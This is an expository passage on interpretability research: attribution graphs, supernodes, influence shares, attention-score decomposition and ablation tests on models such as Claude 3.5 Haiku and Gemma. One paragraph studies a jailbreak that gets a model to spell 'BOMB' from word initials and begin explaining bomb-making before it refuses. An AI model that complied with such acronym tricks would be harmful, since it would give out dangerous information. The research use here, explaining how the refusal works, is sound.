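Real supernodes contain many features like c. Ameisen and colleagues group features by what matters for the prompt, such as similar contexts, effects on the output or edges. They group three features that respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, because the acronym uses only the word's first letter. Their "Michael Jordan" supernode includes features for other celebrities, and one feature that fires more strongly on "synergy" than on Jordan's name. They tried clustering features automatically, by decoder vectors or by the graph's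 edges, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

The same computation can reasonably be grouped in different ways. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* compares a language model's groups with human annotators' groups for several prompts. On a prompt whose answer depends on summer, the model made a "say summer" group, while the annotators made a broader one for seasons and times of year. On an analogy about languages, the model separated countries, nationality adjectives and names of languages, which the annotators had grouped more broadly. The share of influence through "summer" would generally differ from the share through "seasons", so a percentage needs a list of the features it covers.

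### Edges between supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues also have a formula for drawing a simplified graph with one node per supernode. The edge from source supernode $S$ to target supernode $T$ is

$$\text{edge}(T,S) = \frac{\sum_{i \in T} x_i \, r_i}{\sum_{i \in T} x_i}, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \in S} A'(i,j)$$

The index $i$ runs over the members of the target supernode and $j$ over those of the source, and $A'$ holds the normalised edges between individual nodes. The sum $r_i$ is the total input member $i$ receives from the source, and the weight $x_i$ is the fraction of its input that comes from outside its own supernode. The edge between the two supernodes is the average of $r_i$ over the target's members, weighted by $x_i$. A feature driven almost entirely by other members of its supernode gets little weight, because its inputs contain little information about what drives the supernode from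 outside.

In the invented graph, all of t1's input is external, but only 0.4 of t2's is. If $A'$ contains the fractions in the table, the edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.4}{1 + 0.4} = 0.83$$

A plain average would give 0.7. Including c in the group raises the edge to 0.90. But "Dallas" is the only input to these features from outside the group, so the edge should arguably be 1. Rescaling $A'$ so that each member's external inputs sum to 1 would give that value.

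The scaling affects any share calculated by multiplying supernode edges. In the simplified graph, "Texas" has an influence on y of 0.2 directly and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 through "say Austin", for a total of 0.4. Multiplying this total by 0.83 gives 0.33 for the route from "Dallas", but the correct figure is 0.4.

Grouping features into supernodes can also create cycles. In Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other layer by layer. With one supernode for each place, edges run in both directions between the two. A walk can then visit the same supernode more than once, so an influence score is no longer the probability of a visit. It is safer to calculate the share on the graph of single features, by removing the group's rows and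 columns as in the small graph worked by hand, and to use the supernode graph only as an illustration.

### Grouping features by program

A fixed rule for selecting features prevents researchers from picking the ones that fit a preferred explanation. Birardi and Paulo use one such approach, probe prompting, on the Dallas prompt. A language model writes four or five short sentences related to the prompt, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". A program then records where each feature is most active in each sentence and uses thresholds to assign the feature a role and a name.

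Probe sentences can correct a label that looks obvious on one prompt. For example, the program labels a feature in layer 20 of Gemma "say capital" because, in the probe sentences, it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital". On the Dallas prompt alone, the feature might seem to represent the verb "is", because it fires on that word at the end of the prompt. If a feature consistently peaks on one content word, the program names it after that word. It then groups features with the same role and name into a supernode, and leaves out features whose role or name is too inconsistent across the probes.

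Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by swapping states. They started from 49 other states and tried to redirect the model's answer to Austin, using either the program's Dallas groups or a set made by human annotators.

| Features used for Dallas, Texas and Austin | Successful swaps out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Program's supernodes | 40 |
| Human annotators' supernodes | 38 |
| Features with the most influence, regardless of concept | 6 |
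| Random features | 0 |

The difference between the first two rows is too small to rank them. The third row is more informative. The control there mostly failed even though its swaps involved up to nearly three times as much influence as swaps of the program's groups, so what the features represented mattered more than how much influence they had.

Birardi and Paulo counted a swap as a success if any combination of city, state and answer features worked, and they searched for the best injection strength when the default failed. Both choices made success easier, but they gave the random features the same advantages and didn't freeze attention. Across all pairs of states, 72.8% of swaps worked, compared with 41.7% for founders of companies and 18.9% for painters' first names. Birardi and Paulo can't tell whether the grouping, the graphs or the transcoder caused the failures. They tuned the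 thresholds on pilot graphs and didn't measure how sensitive the groups are to those thresholds.

Groups that pass this test equally well can give very different shares. The program put 458 of the Dallas graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes, which gave a Neuronpedia replacement score of 0.53. The human annotators put 21 features into five supernodes, which gave a score of 0.30. These scores count all grouped features, so neither measures the share of influence that passes through Texas, but they show how much a percentage can depend on how many features are grouped, even when interventions give no reason to prefer one grouping.

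Shares are also difficult to compare between prompts. A LessWrong post of November 2025, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, reports that about 64% of features carried over between prompts of similar structure, with an overlap of about 80% to 92% in early layers and 0% to 50% in late ones. The late features in a "say Austin" group may therefore have no counterpart in the graph for another state, so each prompt needs its own grouping. A program can do this grouping consistently. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* used a simpler pipeline that gives feature descriptions directly to a language model, and recovered a supernode for the intermediate step on 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals.

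### How the feature dictionary changes the share

Grouping can only use features that the transcoder has learned, and a larger dictionary often splits a general concept into several specific features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A true "say during" feature would be active on all twelve, but they found none that was. A chart in *Circuit Tracing* shows one feature from a dictionary of 300,000 active on six of the prompts. In the largest dictionary, with 30 million features, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt.

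Splitting lowers the share of each feature without changing the model. In the invented graph, t2 has a share of 35%. If a larger dictionary replaced it with two equal features side by side, each would have 17.5%. The share of the whole "Texas" group would still be 40% if the researcher found both halves. If the researcher left out one half because its label was unhelpful, the group's share would fall to 33%. A smaller dictionary splits features less but captures less of the model's computation.

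Ameisen and colleagues also describe feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a dictionary might have a feature for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles. If a "Dallas" feature similarly absorbed some of what "Texas" would otherwise represent, the graph could show a large shortcut even though the model used the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

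Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can remove an intermediate node from the graph. For example, the CLT reduces a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features to layer 1. The model may need such a chain because the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so early information becomes relatively weaker unless later layers amplify it. A Copenhagen feature in the middle of the chain can have a large share in the per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph but no share in the CLT graph, because it has no node there.

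Grouping all the Copenhagen features would solve this if the chain did nothing except amplify. But the CLT graph also omits the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark. If the model really performs this exchange, some of the influence that passes back and forth may appear as a direct effect of the early Copenhagen features, which would make the share through Denmark too low. With PLTs, by contrast, if the dictionary lacks one feature in a long chain, the path breaks there and a researcher can't trace it back to the prompt. Calculating the share with both would show how much it depends on the choice of transcoder, but not which figure is closer to the model.

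### When an intermediate feature is a plan

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (April 2026) sets a stricter standard for intermediate features. It builds on an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku write a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features there and added a feature for "green", the probability of the final word changed. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect.

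The 2026 study counts a representation as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce a specific word or concept later than the next token (forward planning) and to write a context that fits that word (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", an "Austin" feature might be active on "Texas" and cause the model to say "Austin" two words later. This would meet the condition for forward planning, but backward planning would also require the feature to cause the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

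The main test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", the model has to anticipate a word like "accountant". The study examined the graphs of five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them produced "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, but only the largest did the same for "an". The two smallest always produced "a".

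The study counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word (or its beginning) or had that word in at least five of its ten most activating texts. It then measured the share of the total flow between the inputs and the logits that passed through these features as a set. More of the flow passed through planning features when models correctly chose "an" than when they failed. For "a", the difference was smaller and in the other direction.

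The share was never large. The study suggests that much of the influence passes through features that promote articles in general, which raise the logits of both "a" and "an" without helping the model choose "an" over "a". The same could happen in the Dallas graph, where "say a capital" contributes to the logits of other capitals as well as that of "Austin". Tracing back from the difference between two logits would show more directly why the model chose one token over the other.

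Despite the small shares, the interventions had clear effects. In examples that a model had got right, setting the planning features to zero lowered the probability of the correct article only when that article was "an". In examples that a model had got wrong, raising the features to five times their usual activity greatly improved its performance on "an" and did almost nothing for "a". This also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often failed without it. Multiplying random features by five didn't help.

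Most of the useful effect of the planning features passes through later features, such as those that promote "a" or "an". To test whether an "accountant" feature just happens to point in a direction that raises the logit of "an", without any planning, the study changed the planning features again but froze all other features, so that only direct effects remained. Zeroing the planning features then did less harm, and boosting them hurt about as often as it helped. The study also found similar planning in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" before "1". The model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but it's much less plausible that it treats "is 1 dog left" as one.

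Rhyming couplets were harder. The study gave the models 985 first lines on 43 topics, and the larger models completed the rhyme more than half the time. They often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones showed no backward planning, meaning the early rhyme features did not shape the words before the rhyme.

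## Influence the graph leaves out: suppressed features and the choice of where to attend

The "Texas" features can have a share of the influence on "Austin" because they are active on the prompt. A feature can also affect an answer by staying inactive, and a word can affect it by making an attention head attend to another word. An attribution graph has no path for either kind of influence, so a flow share is a share of only the influence that the graph contains.

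### Known names and the "can't answer" features

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure. But when given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside the format of a conversation, it guessed pickleball. The model's later training as an assistant discourages such guesses, and the researchers wanted to find the mechanism.

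The Batkin graph traces influence back from the first token of the apology. Sports features push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. This group gets direct input from features that fire on almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, which suggests that the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names also push the model to decline, and they too seem to turn on by default whenever a name appears.

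When the question names Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. Each feature in that group was then either less active than on the Batkin prompt or completely inactive. Edge weights scale with the source feature's activation, so an inactive feature's outgoing edges are all zero. It has no path to "Basketball" and no flow share, and the known-name features' effect in switching it off isn't counted.

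As an invented example of how much this can hide, suppose a "can't answer" feature c receives 5 from the conversation format and a negative input from a known-name feature k. Each unit of c lowers the "Basketball" logit by 1, and the rest of the graph contributes 9 to that logit. Assume that k affects the logit only through c and that the influence score uses absolute values.

| Input from k to c | Activation of c | Logit | Influence score of k | Logit lost on removing k |
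|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 6 | 7.1% | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| −4 | 1 | 8 | 4.4% | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| −6 | 0 | 9 | 0% | 5 of 9 (56%) |

As the suppression gets stronger, k matters more to the answer but its score falls. Signed scores would match the effect of removal in the first two rows, at 33% and 50%, but would then also drop to zero because c no longer has an edge.

Interventions in the model itself mostly support Lindsey and colleagues' account. When they activated the known-name features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport (sometimes chess). When they inhibited the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it decline to answer about Jordan. The researchers also needed activations that were quite high compared with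 those on the original prompts to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Comparing paired prompts

A researcher who already suspects that an inactive feature matters can add it to the graph and trace its inputs. In the last row of the table, this would show that c has a pre-activation of −1, the sum of 5 from the conversation format and −6 from k. This explains why c is off, but c still has no share of the influence on "Basketball" because its outgoing edge remains zero.

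Choosing which feature to add is hard because a large transcoder has tens of millions of features that are inactive on any given prompt, and almost all of them are irrelevant. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search by pairing a prompt that has a known name with one that has an unknown name, and looking at features active on at least one of the two. The "can't answer" features stand out in this comparison because they are strongly active for Batkin.

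The comparison also provides a baseline for measuring a contribution. If c activates at 5 on the Batkin prompt and 0 on the Jordan prompt, the drop adds 5 to the "Basketball" logit, and a researcher can trace it back to k. However, any share calculated this way is a share of the difference between two prompts. If the Jordan prompt were compared with a question about another famous athlete instead, c would probably be off on both and would again be left out of the attribution.

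Features found through one pair of prompts can help explain the model's behaviour on others. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues found that several of the known-name features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active. When they inhibited these features substantially, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. Recognition of Karpathy's name seems to have led the model to answer as if it could also identify his papers.

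A researcher can build an attribution graph without a hypothesis and find steps that nobody expected, but choosing a pair of prompts to compare requires a guess about what matters. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a less guided search, which would ablate active features and look for inactive ones that are only "one ablation away" from switching on. In the example, removing k would reveal c. But if two known-name features each supplied −6, removing either would leave c at −1, still off, and the search would miss it. Such redundancy is a realistic concern because both "known entity" and "known answer" features inhibit the "can't answer" group.

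Looking at a transcoder's weights across all prompts doesn't remove the problem. Many of these weights are interference, meaning connections that play no useful role. An obvious way to filter them out is to keep only connections between features that fire together, but this would also discard the connection between a feature and one it reliably prevents from firing.

### Where to look and what to copy

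Attention leaves a different gap. An attention head's pattern of weights comes from scores, which the head computes for the current position and every earlier one. The position that receives information is the query, and each position it could come from is a key. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the score and the weight are

$$s(q,k) = x_q^{\mathsf T}\,W_{QK}\,x_k, \qquad \alpha(q,k) = \frac{e^{s(q,k)}}{\sum_{k'} e^{s(q,k')}}$$

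where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of trained weights. The exponential formula, known as softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1, so keys compete for attention. The head then adds

$$\sum_k \alpha(q,k)\,W_{OV}\,x_k$$

to the residual stream at the query position. Researchers call the score calculation the query-key (QK) circuit and the copying the output-value (OV) circuit. A LessWrong post, *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, sums up the division as where to look and what information to pass forward.

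The local replacement model holds the attention weights $\alpha$, which the QK circuit computes, constant. The graph therefore has edges for effects that pass through the OV circuit, but none for effects on $\alpha$ itself.

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the result on "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier name to "say Sally" features and to the logit. In effect, it attributes "Sally" to the earlier occurrence of "Sally". It leaves out the more interesting step, which is how the model picked that word from all the others. Research on small models had already explained this behaviour, called induction, by showing that an attention head attends to the word that followed the previous occurrence of the current word ("Aunt"). Ameisen and colleagues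 concede that their graph could count as a step backwards on such prompts.

Suppose a head on the second "Aunt" splits its attention between "Sally" and one other word. A match between a feature on "Aunt" and a feature on "Sally" gives "Sally" a score of 2.2, while the other word scores 0. The weight on "Sally" is then $e^{2.2}/(e^{2.2}+1) = 0.9$. If full attention to "Sally" would add 10 to its logit, the head adds 9. The graph shows a single edge of 9 from "Sally" to the answer, and the feature on "Aunt" has a flow share of zero. Without that feature, both words would score 0 and get a weight of 0.5, so the head would add only 5.

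Unlike reconstruction errors, the missing 4 units don't lower any of the graph's quality scores. Freezing attention removes the influence of "Aunt" from both the numerator of the share (the flow through any chosen feature) and the denominator (the total flow). The graph has a replacement score of 1, with 100% of the influence traced to the prompt, although it omits the choice of where to attend, which the answer depends on.

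A low share can have the same cause. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has minimal influence on "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects attention patterns.

The gap is more serious when nobody can guess the missing step. Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B". In the graph, this answer comes from a feature that fires on tokens following "(b)" and directly from the letter "B", but the graph does not show how the model knew that 1945 was right. Further investigation found three features that seem to fire on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that they are crucial. How they worked through attention remained largely conjecture.

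Freezing attention can reverse the result of an experiment. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak prompt that gets Claude 3.5 Haiku to spell out "BOMB" from the initials of other words and start explaining how to make one. After a sentence, the model begins to refuse with the word "However", which the graph attributes partly to "new sentence" features. When the researchers set those features to zero and kept attention frozen, the model mostly refused directly, without the "However". When they let the attention patterns respond to the same change, the model kept complying. The features therefore contribute to the refusal mainly through their effect on attention, which the graph leaves out.

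Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs provided satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. The estimate is their own judgement of graphs with frozen attention, and it doesn't separate failures caused by attention from those caused by inactive features, error nodes or complexity. They also stress that their published examples are success cases, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Shares of influence computed on published graphs therefore come mostly from prompts where the graph contained something worth finding.

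### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover the choice of where to attend. They start from the fact that the score is bilinear: with the key vector fixed it is linear in the query vector, and the other way round. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs. Write $a_i$ and $v_i$ for the activation and vector of a feature at the query position, and $a_j$ and $v_j$ for one at the key position. Multiplying out gives

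$$s(q,k) = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,a_j\,\big(v_i^{\mathsf T}\,W_{QK}\,v_j\big) + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

The extra terms arise because features never reproduce a vector completely. The query and key sides each also have a constant bias and a leftover error, which combine with every term on the other side. With all terms included, the sum equals the score exactly. In the "Aunt" example, a query feature with activation 2 and a key feature with activation 1.1 would contribute 2.2 if the factor in brackets were 1.

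The number of terms grows quickly. A hundred active features at each of two positions give 10,000 pairs for one head and one choice of positions. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and inspect the largest. Ge and colleagues had already used this decomposition in 2024, and *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) applied it to a two-layer model, where it produced a clear graph of induction.

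A list of pairs is useful only if a researcher knows which heads to look at, and edges between transcoder features don't show this. An edge that spans several layers adds up every route through the heads in between, and at each layer the signal can pass through one of the heads or skip them all. With ten heads per layer and five layers, there are 11⁵ (about 160,000) routes, before counting the positions each could pass through.

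Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that no edge can pass through more than one head in a row. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after each layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge is then the sum of a part carried by attention, a part carried by the MLP and a part carried by the residual connection. For a source feature $s$ at position $p_s$ and a target feature $t$ at position $p_t$, the attention part is

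$$\sum_h a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^{\mathsf T}\,W_{OV}^{h}\,v_s\big)\,\alpha_h(p_t,p_s)$$

Each term of the sum is the head loading of one head $h$, the amount that head contributes to this edge. A researcher starts from an important edge, finds the heads with the largest loadings, and identifies the feature pairs that made those heads attend there.

The change makes edges through MLPs nonlinear, whereas they are linear with transcoders, so an attribution may hold only very close to the original prompt. A share from one of the new graphs is therefore not directly comparable with a share from a transcoder graph. The team had also tried a transcoder-like replacement for attention layers, and autoencoders on the attention output combined with ordinary transcoders, but both accumulated more error from layer to layer, until error nodes dominated the attributions.

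### What the pairs recover

A small set of heads carries "Sally" forward to the second "Aunt". Their scores combine two heuristics, one favoring any name and the other favoring the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the "Sally" position in the QK circuit of only the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. The content available for copying stayed the same, but the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

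They probably needed so many heads because later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending. Fewer than half as many were enough when the attention patterns of all other heads were frozen. This matters for any measure of a head's importance, since the effect of disabling a head depends on whether the rest of the model is allowed to adjust.

The "Sally" position also has to carry the information that it follows "Aunt". The relevant heads match "first name" features on the query side with features for titles before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the key side. Together, these steps provide the explanation missing from the original graph.

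On the World War II question, the pairs confirm much of what had been conjecture. The heads that carry "B" to the answer respond to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. Part of this response comes from the query-side bias, so these heads always tend to attend to correct answers, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested the mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and injecting them into A or C, and report that the experiments validated it. The graph suggests that the model recognised 1945 as correct by combining features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the war's end in the question, but error nodes hide the rest of this step.

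In another case, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this in the pairs. In both versions, features on "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, but differences in this input between the versions don't explain why the answers differ.

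The two versions of the question differ in which attention heads carry the signal. One set, called concordance heads, attends to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and another set, called discordance heads, does so when it doesn't. The pair of "yellow" and "banana" raises the scores of the first set and lowers those of the second, and "red" and "banana" have the opposite effect. Strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature on the query side of these heads was enough to change "Yes" to "No". The same heads appeared to distinguish correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones. With attention frozen, "banana" could have a similar flow share in both versions of the question, and the share would not reflect the comparison that decides the answer.

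### What remains open

The pairs explain a key's score, but the head copies in proportion to a weight that also depends on the scores of all the other keys. A pair that adds 3 to every key's score changes nothing, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A researcher can account for this by attributing the difference between two keys' scores, which is still a sum over pairs, but has to choose which key to compare against. Kamath and colleagues have the terms for every position, including the negative ones that keep a head from attending elsewhere, but they have no automatic way to find the important terms and rely on manual inspection.

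The graph also leaves out some of the influence of position. Many models rotate the query and key vectors by an amount that depends on each word's position, so part of the attention score comes from positional information that no feature in the residual stream represents. This could matter for induction when, for example, a text mentions several aunts and the model presumably has to use the most recent one. The researchers left that question for later work.

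Having fewer active heads would make the inspection easier. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. Across ten pruned graphs, reaching 90% of the attribution took on average 16.1 times fewer query-key position pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. However, the graphs describe the retrained model, and the attention patterns in the original may have different causes.

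None of this is part of the usual method yet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes circuit tracing as fixing attention patterns. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* is motivated by the field's lack of tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. It looks for interpretable components shared by queries and keys.

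### Can influence from pairs be part of one total?

A flow share needs a total to divide by, and an ordinary attribution graph has one because the inputs to each node add up. A pair of features contributes a product, which doesn't divide naturally between its factors. In the "Aunt" example, removing either feature removes the whole 2.2, so the two effects add up to 4.4, twice the score. When a random walk back from the answer reaches a pair, it would have to choose one feature by a rule that doesn't come from the model, or split and follow both. If it splits, the chances of ending at each token and error node no longer sum to 1.

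The content that the head copies is a third factor. The logit contribution of 9 in the example requires the content of "Sally", and it also requires a match between the query feature and the key feature to raise the attention weight from 0.5 to 0.9. Three ways of assigning credit give very different results:

| Contribution | Attention frozen | Logit lost on removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
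| Content copied from "Sally" | 9 | 9 | 6.33 |
| Query feature on "Aunt" | 0 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Key feature on "Sally" | 0 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Sum | 9 | 17 | 9 |

The Shapley value, an average over every order of adding the contributions, restores a total of 9 and gives the query feature 15% of it. This single total depends on a rule for sharing products and on an assumption about where the head would attend without the match. If the head could attend to nine other words instead of one, and the match still gave "Sally" a weight of 0.9, the weight without the match would be 0.1 and the query feature's credit would double to 30%, even though the head would copy the same content in both cases.

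Kamath and colleagues keep the two kinds of influence separate, with head loadings on the edges and feature pairs in their own list. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced a tool on Neuronpedia that goes further by including attention units as nodes in graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. For each of these nodes, it lists the strongest pairs and the strongest marginal contributors. A feature's marginal contribution is the sum of its terms over all its partners, so each feature again has a single number.

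Such numbers don't show which features work together. When the prompt about Aunt Sally instead mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that "Mary" features on the query side interact with "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side, while features for the names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, were weak. All these features could have large marginal contributions, but removing the "token after 'Mary'" features would leave the "Mary" features with almost nothing to match, while hardly affecting the interaction between the aunt and uncle features.

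## Does a large share predict a large effect? Tests by ablation

In the small graph worked by hand, ablating a feature lowered the logit by exactly the fraction its influence score predicted. That graph had no thresholds or negative edges, and it perfectly matched the system it described. Real graphs don't meet these conditions, so researchers have to test whether a feature with a large share of the influence also has a large effect.

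Ameisen and colleagues compared influence scores with the effects of ablating single features and found roughly the same ordering of features in both. They also compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original model and found differences that grow from layer to layer.

### Removing a feature that writes to many layers

To ablate a per-layer transcoder feature, a researcher subtracts its contribution from the output of one MLP. A cross-layer feature contributes to the MLP outputs of many layers, and subtracting these contributions one by one while the model runs can count some of them twice. Suppose a feature accounts for one unit of MLP output in layer 2 and one in layer 3, and the unit in layer 3 arises only because that layer's MLP responds to the unit from layer 2. Subtracting the layer 2 unit therefore removes the layer 3 unit too. If the researcher then subtracts the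 layer 3 unit as well, the ablation removes three units in total instead of two, and the excess can grow over further layers.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, take the MLP outputs from an undisturbed run, subtract the feature's contribution to each output in the range, and hold the outputs at the resulting values. They also keep attention patterns frozen throughout. Only the MLPs after the range can then change their outputs.

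A feature's measured effect depends on where the range ends. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, suppressing a feature in layer 1 may weaken another in layer 3, but the MLPs in layers 4 and 5 can't respond to that change. If it extends to the last layer, no MLP can respond, so the experiment no longer tests how the model responds. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features act on "DAG" mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before the range reached layer 13, and to shrink as it extended further. For their interventions on supernodes in this graph, they used the end layer that suppressed the answer most.

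Another method, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range after each change. This captures knock-on effects, but the repeated encoding and decoding adds errors that can cascade.

A direct edge is nearly certain to pass a test by constrained patching, because the test repeats the calculation that produced the edge. It is certain to pass if the range of patched layers ends at the target feature's own layer. Indirect effects are the real test, because they appear as predicted only if the model's own MLPs respond to the disturbance as the transcoder features do.

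### Influence scores against single ablations

For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature and measured how much the model's output changed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions over the next token. The researchers then checked how well three quantities predicted this change: the feature's activation, its direct edge to the logit, and its influence score. They took logarithms of both the predictor and the change before computing each correlation, and repeated the test for different layer ranges. The influence score predicted the effect best, followed by the direct edge and then activation. They give the correlations only in a chart.

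The result supports counting indirect paths, which direct edges don't include. It doesn't show that a feature with 20% of the influence accounts for 20% of any measured effect. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If the answer has a probability of 65%, lowering its logit by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.0011, and lowering it by 0.2 gives 0.0046. Ablating a feature with twice the effect on the logit therefore produces about four times the divergence. This relation is a straight line on logarithmic scales, so the correlation would be perfect even though the percentages didn't match.

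Ameisen and colleagues also tested how features affect one another. They again ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, this time always patching the feature's own layer and the next two (they call this choice arbitrary). They recorded the change in each downstream feature as a fraction of its original activation, ignoring the sign because influence scores have none. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the ablated feature's influence on the downstream feature was 0.72 on average. In scatter plots for three of their examples, relatively few pairs of features had a large influence and no effect, or a small influence and a large effect.

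This correlation covers all downstream features, including those the source acts on directly. Agreement is nearly guaranteed for those features, so the correlation for indirect effects alone may well be lower.

### What a rank correlation says about a percentage

A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if both put the items in the same order, and 0 if the orders have no tendency to agree or disagree. The sizes of the numbers don't matter, as these invented features show:

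| Feature | Share of influence | Effect of ablation, model 1 | Effect of ablation, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 40% | 9% | 90% |
| b | 30% | 4% | 60% |
| c | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| d | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| e | 5% | 1% | 1% |

The correlation between share and effect is 1 in both models. In the first model, every feature's share is much larger than its effect. In the second, the top two features have shares smaller than their effects, and the rest have shares larger than theirs.

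A correlation of 0.72 supports claims about order. If influence and effect followed a joint normal distribution, perhaps after rescaling each, then of two randomly chosen cases, the one with the larger influence would also have the larger effect about 76% of the time. Influence is therefore a good guide to which features to test first. But the correlation covers all the pairs in a graph, and most of these are weak, since a tenth of the nodes typically account for most of the influence. Researchers usually report shares for a few of the strongest features, and the order among those could be much more or much less reliable than the average.

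### Comparing the two models as wholes

Ablating existing features tests individual claims based on a graph. To test the local replacement model more generally, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed it and the original model in the same way at a single token position. They added a feature's encoder vector, added a random direction, or changed a feature further upstream. They kept attention patterns frozen in both models and allowed inactive features to become active. At each later layer, they subtracted the undisturbed activations from the disturbed ones to get a vector for the change in each model.

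One layer after the disturbance, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 1 means that they point the same way, and 0 that they are perpendicular. If the error is relative to the squared length of the real change, predicting no change at all would give an error of 1. The two figures would fit a predicted change that has the right size but points about 37 degrees away from the real one:

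$$1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

These are rounded averages. For the largest dictionary of the 18-layer model, the cosine similarity in the next layer was between 60% and 80%, depending on the layer and the kind of disturbance.

Errors in direction grow gradually over later layers, but errors in size compound much faster, to a degree that Ameisen and colleagues call "catastrophically detrimental". They suspect that the cause is the frozen normalisation denominators, which don't adjust when a disturbance changes the size of the residual stream.

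Larger dictionaries made the errors in size worse and slightly reduced the agreement in direction. They also raise the replacement score, so a transcoder with a higher score can predict the model's responses less accurately. Per-layer transcoders predicted direction about as well as cross-layer ones. Their errors in size were smaller after one layer but, in the largest dictionaries, grew slightly faster after that.

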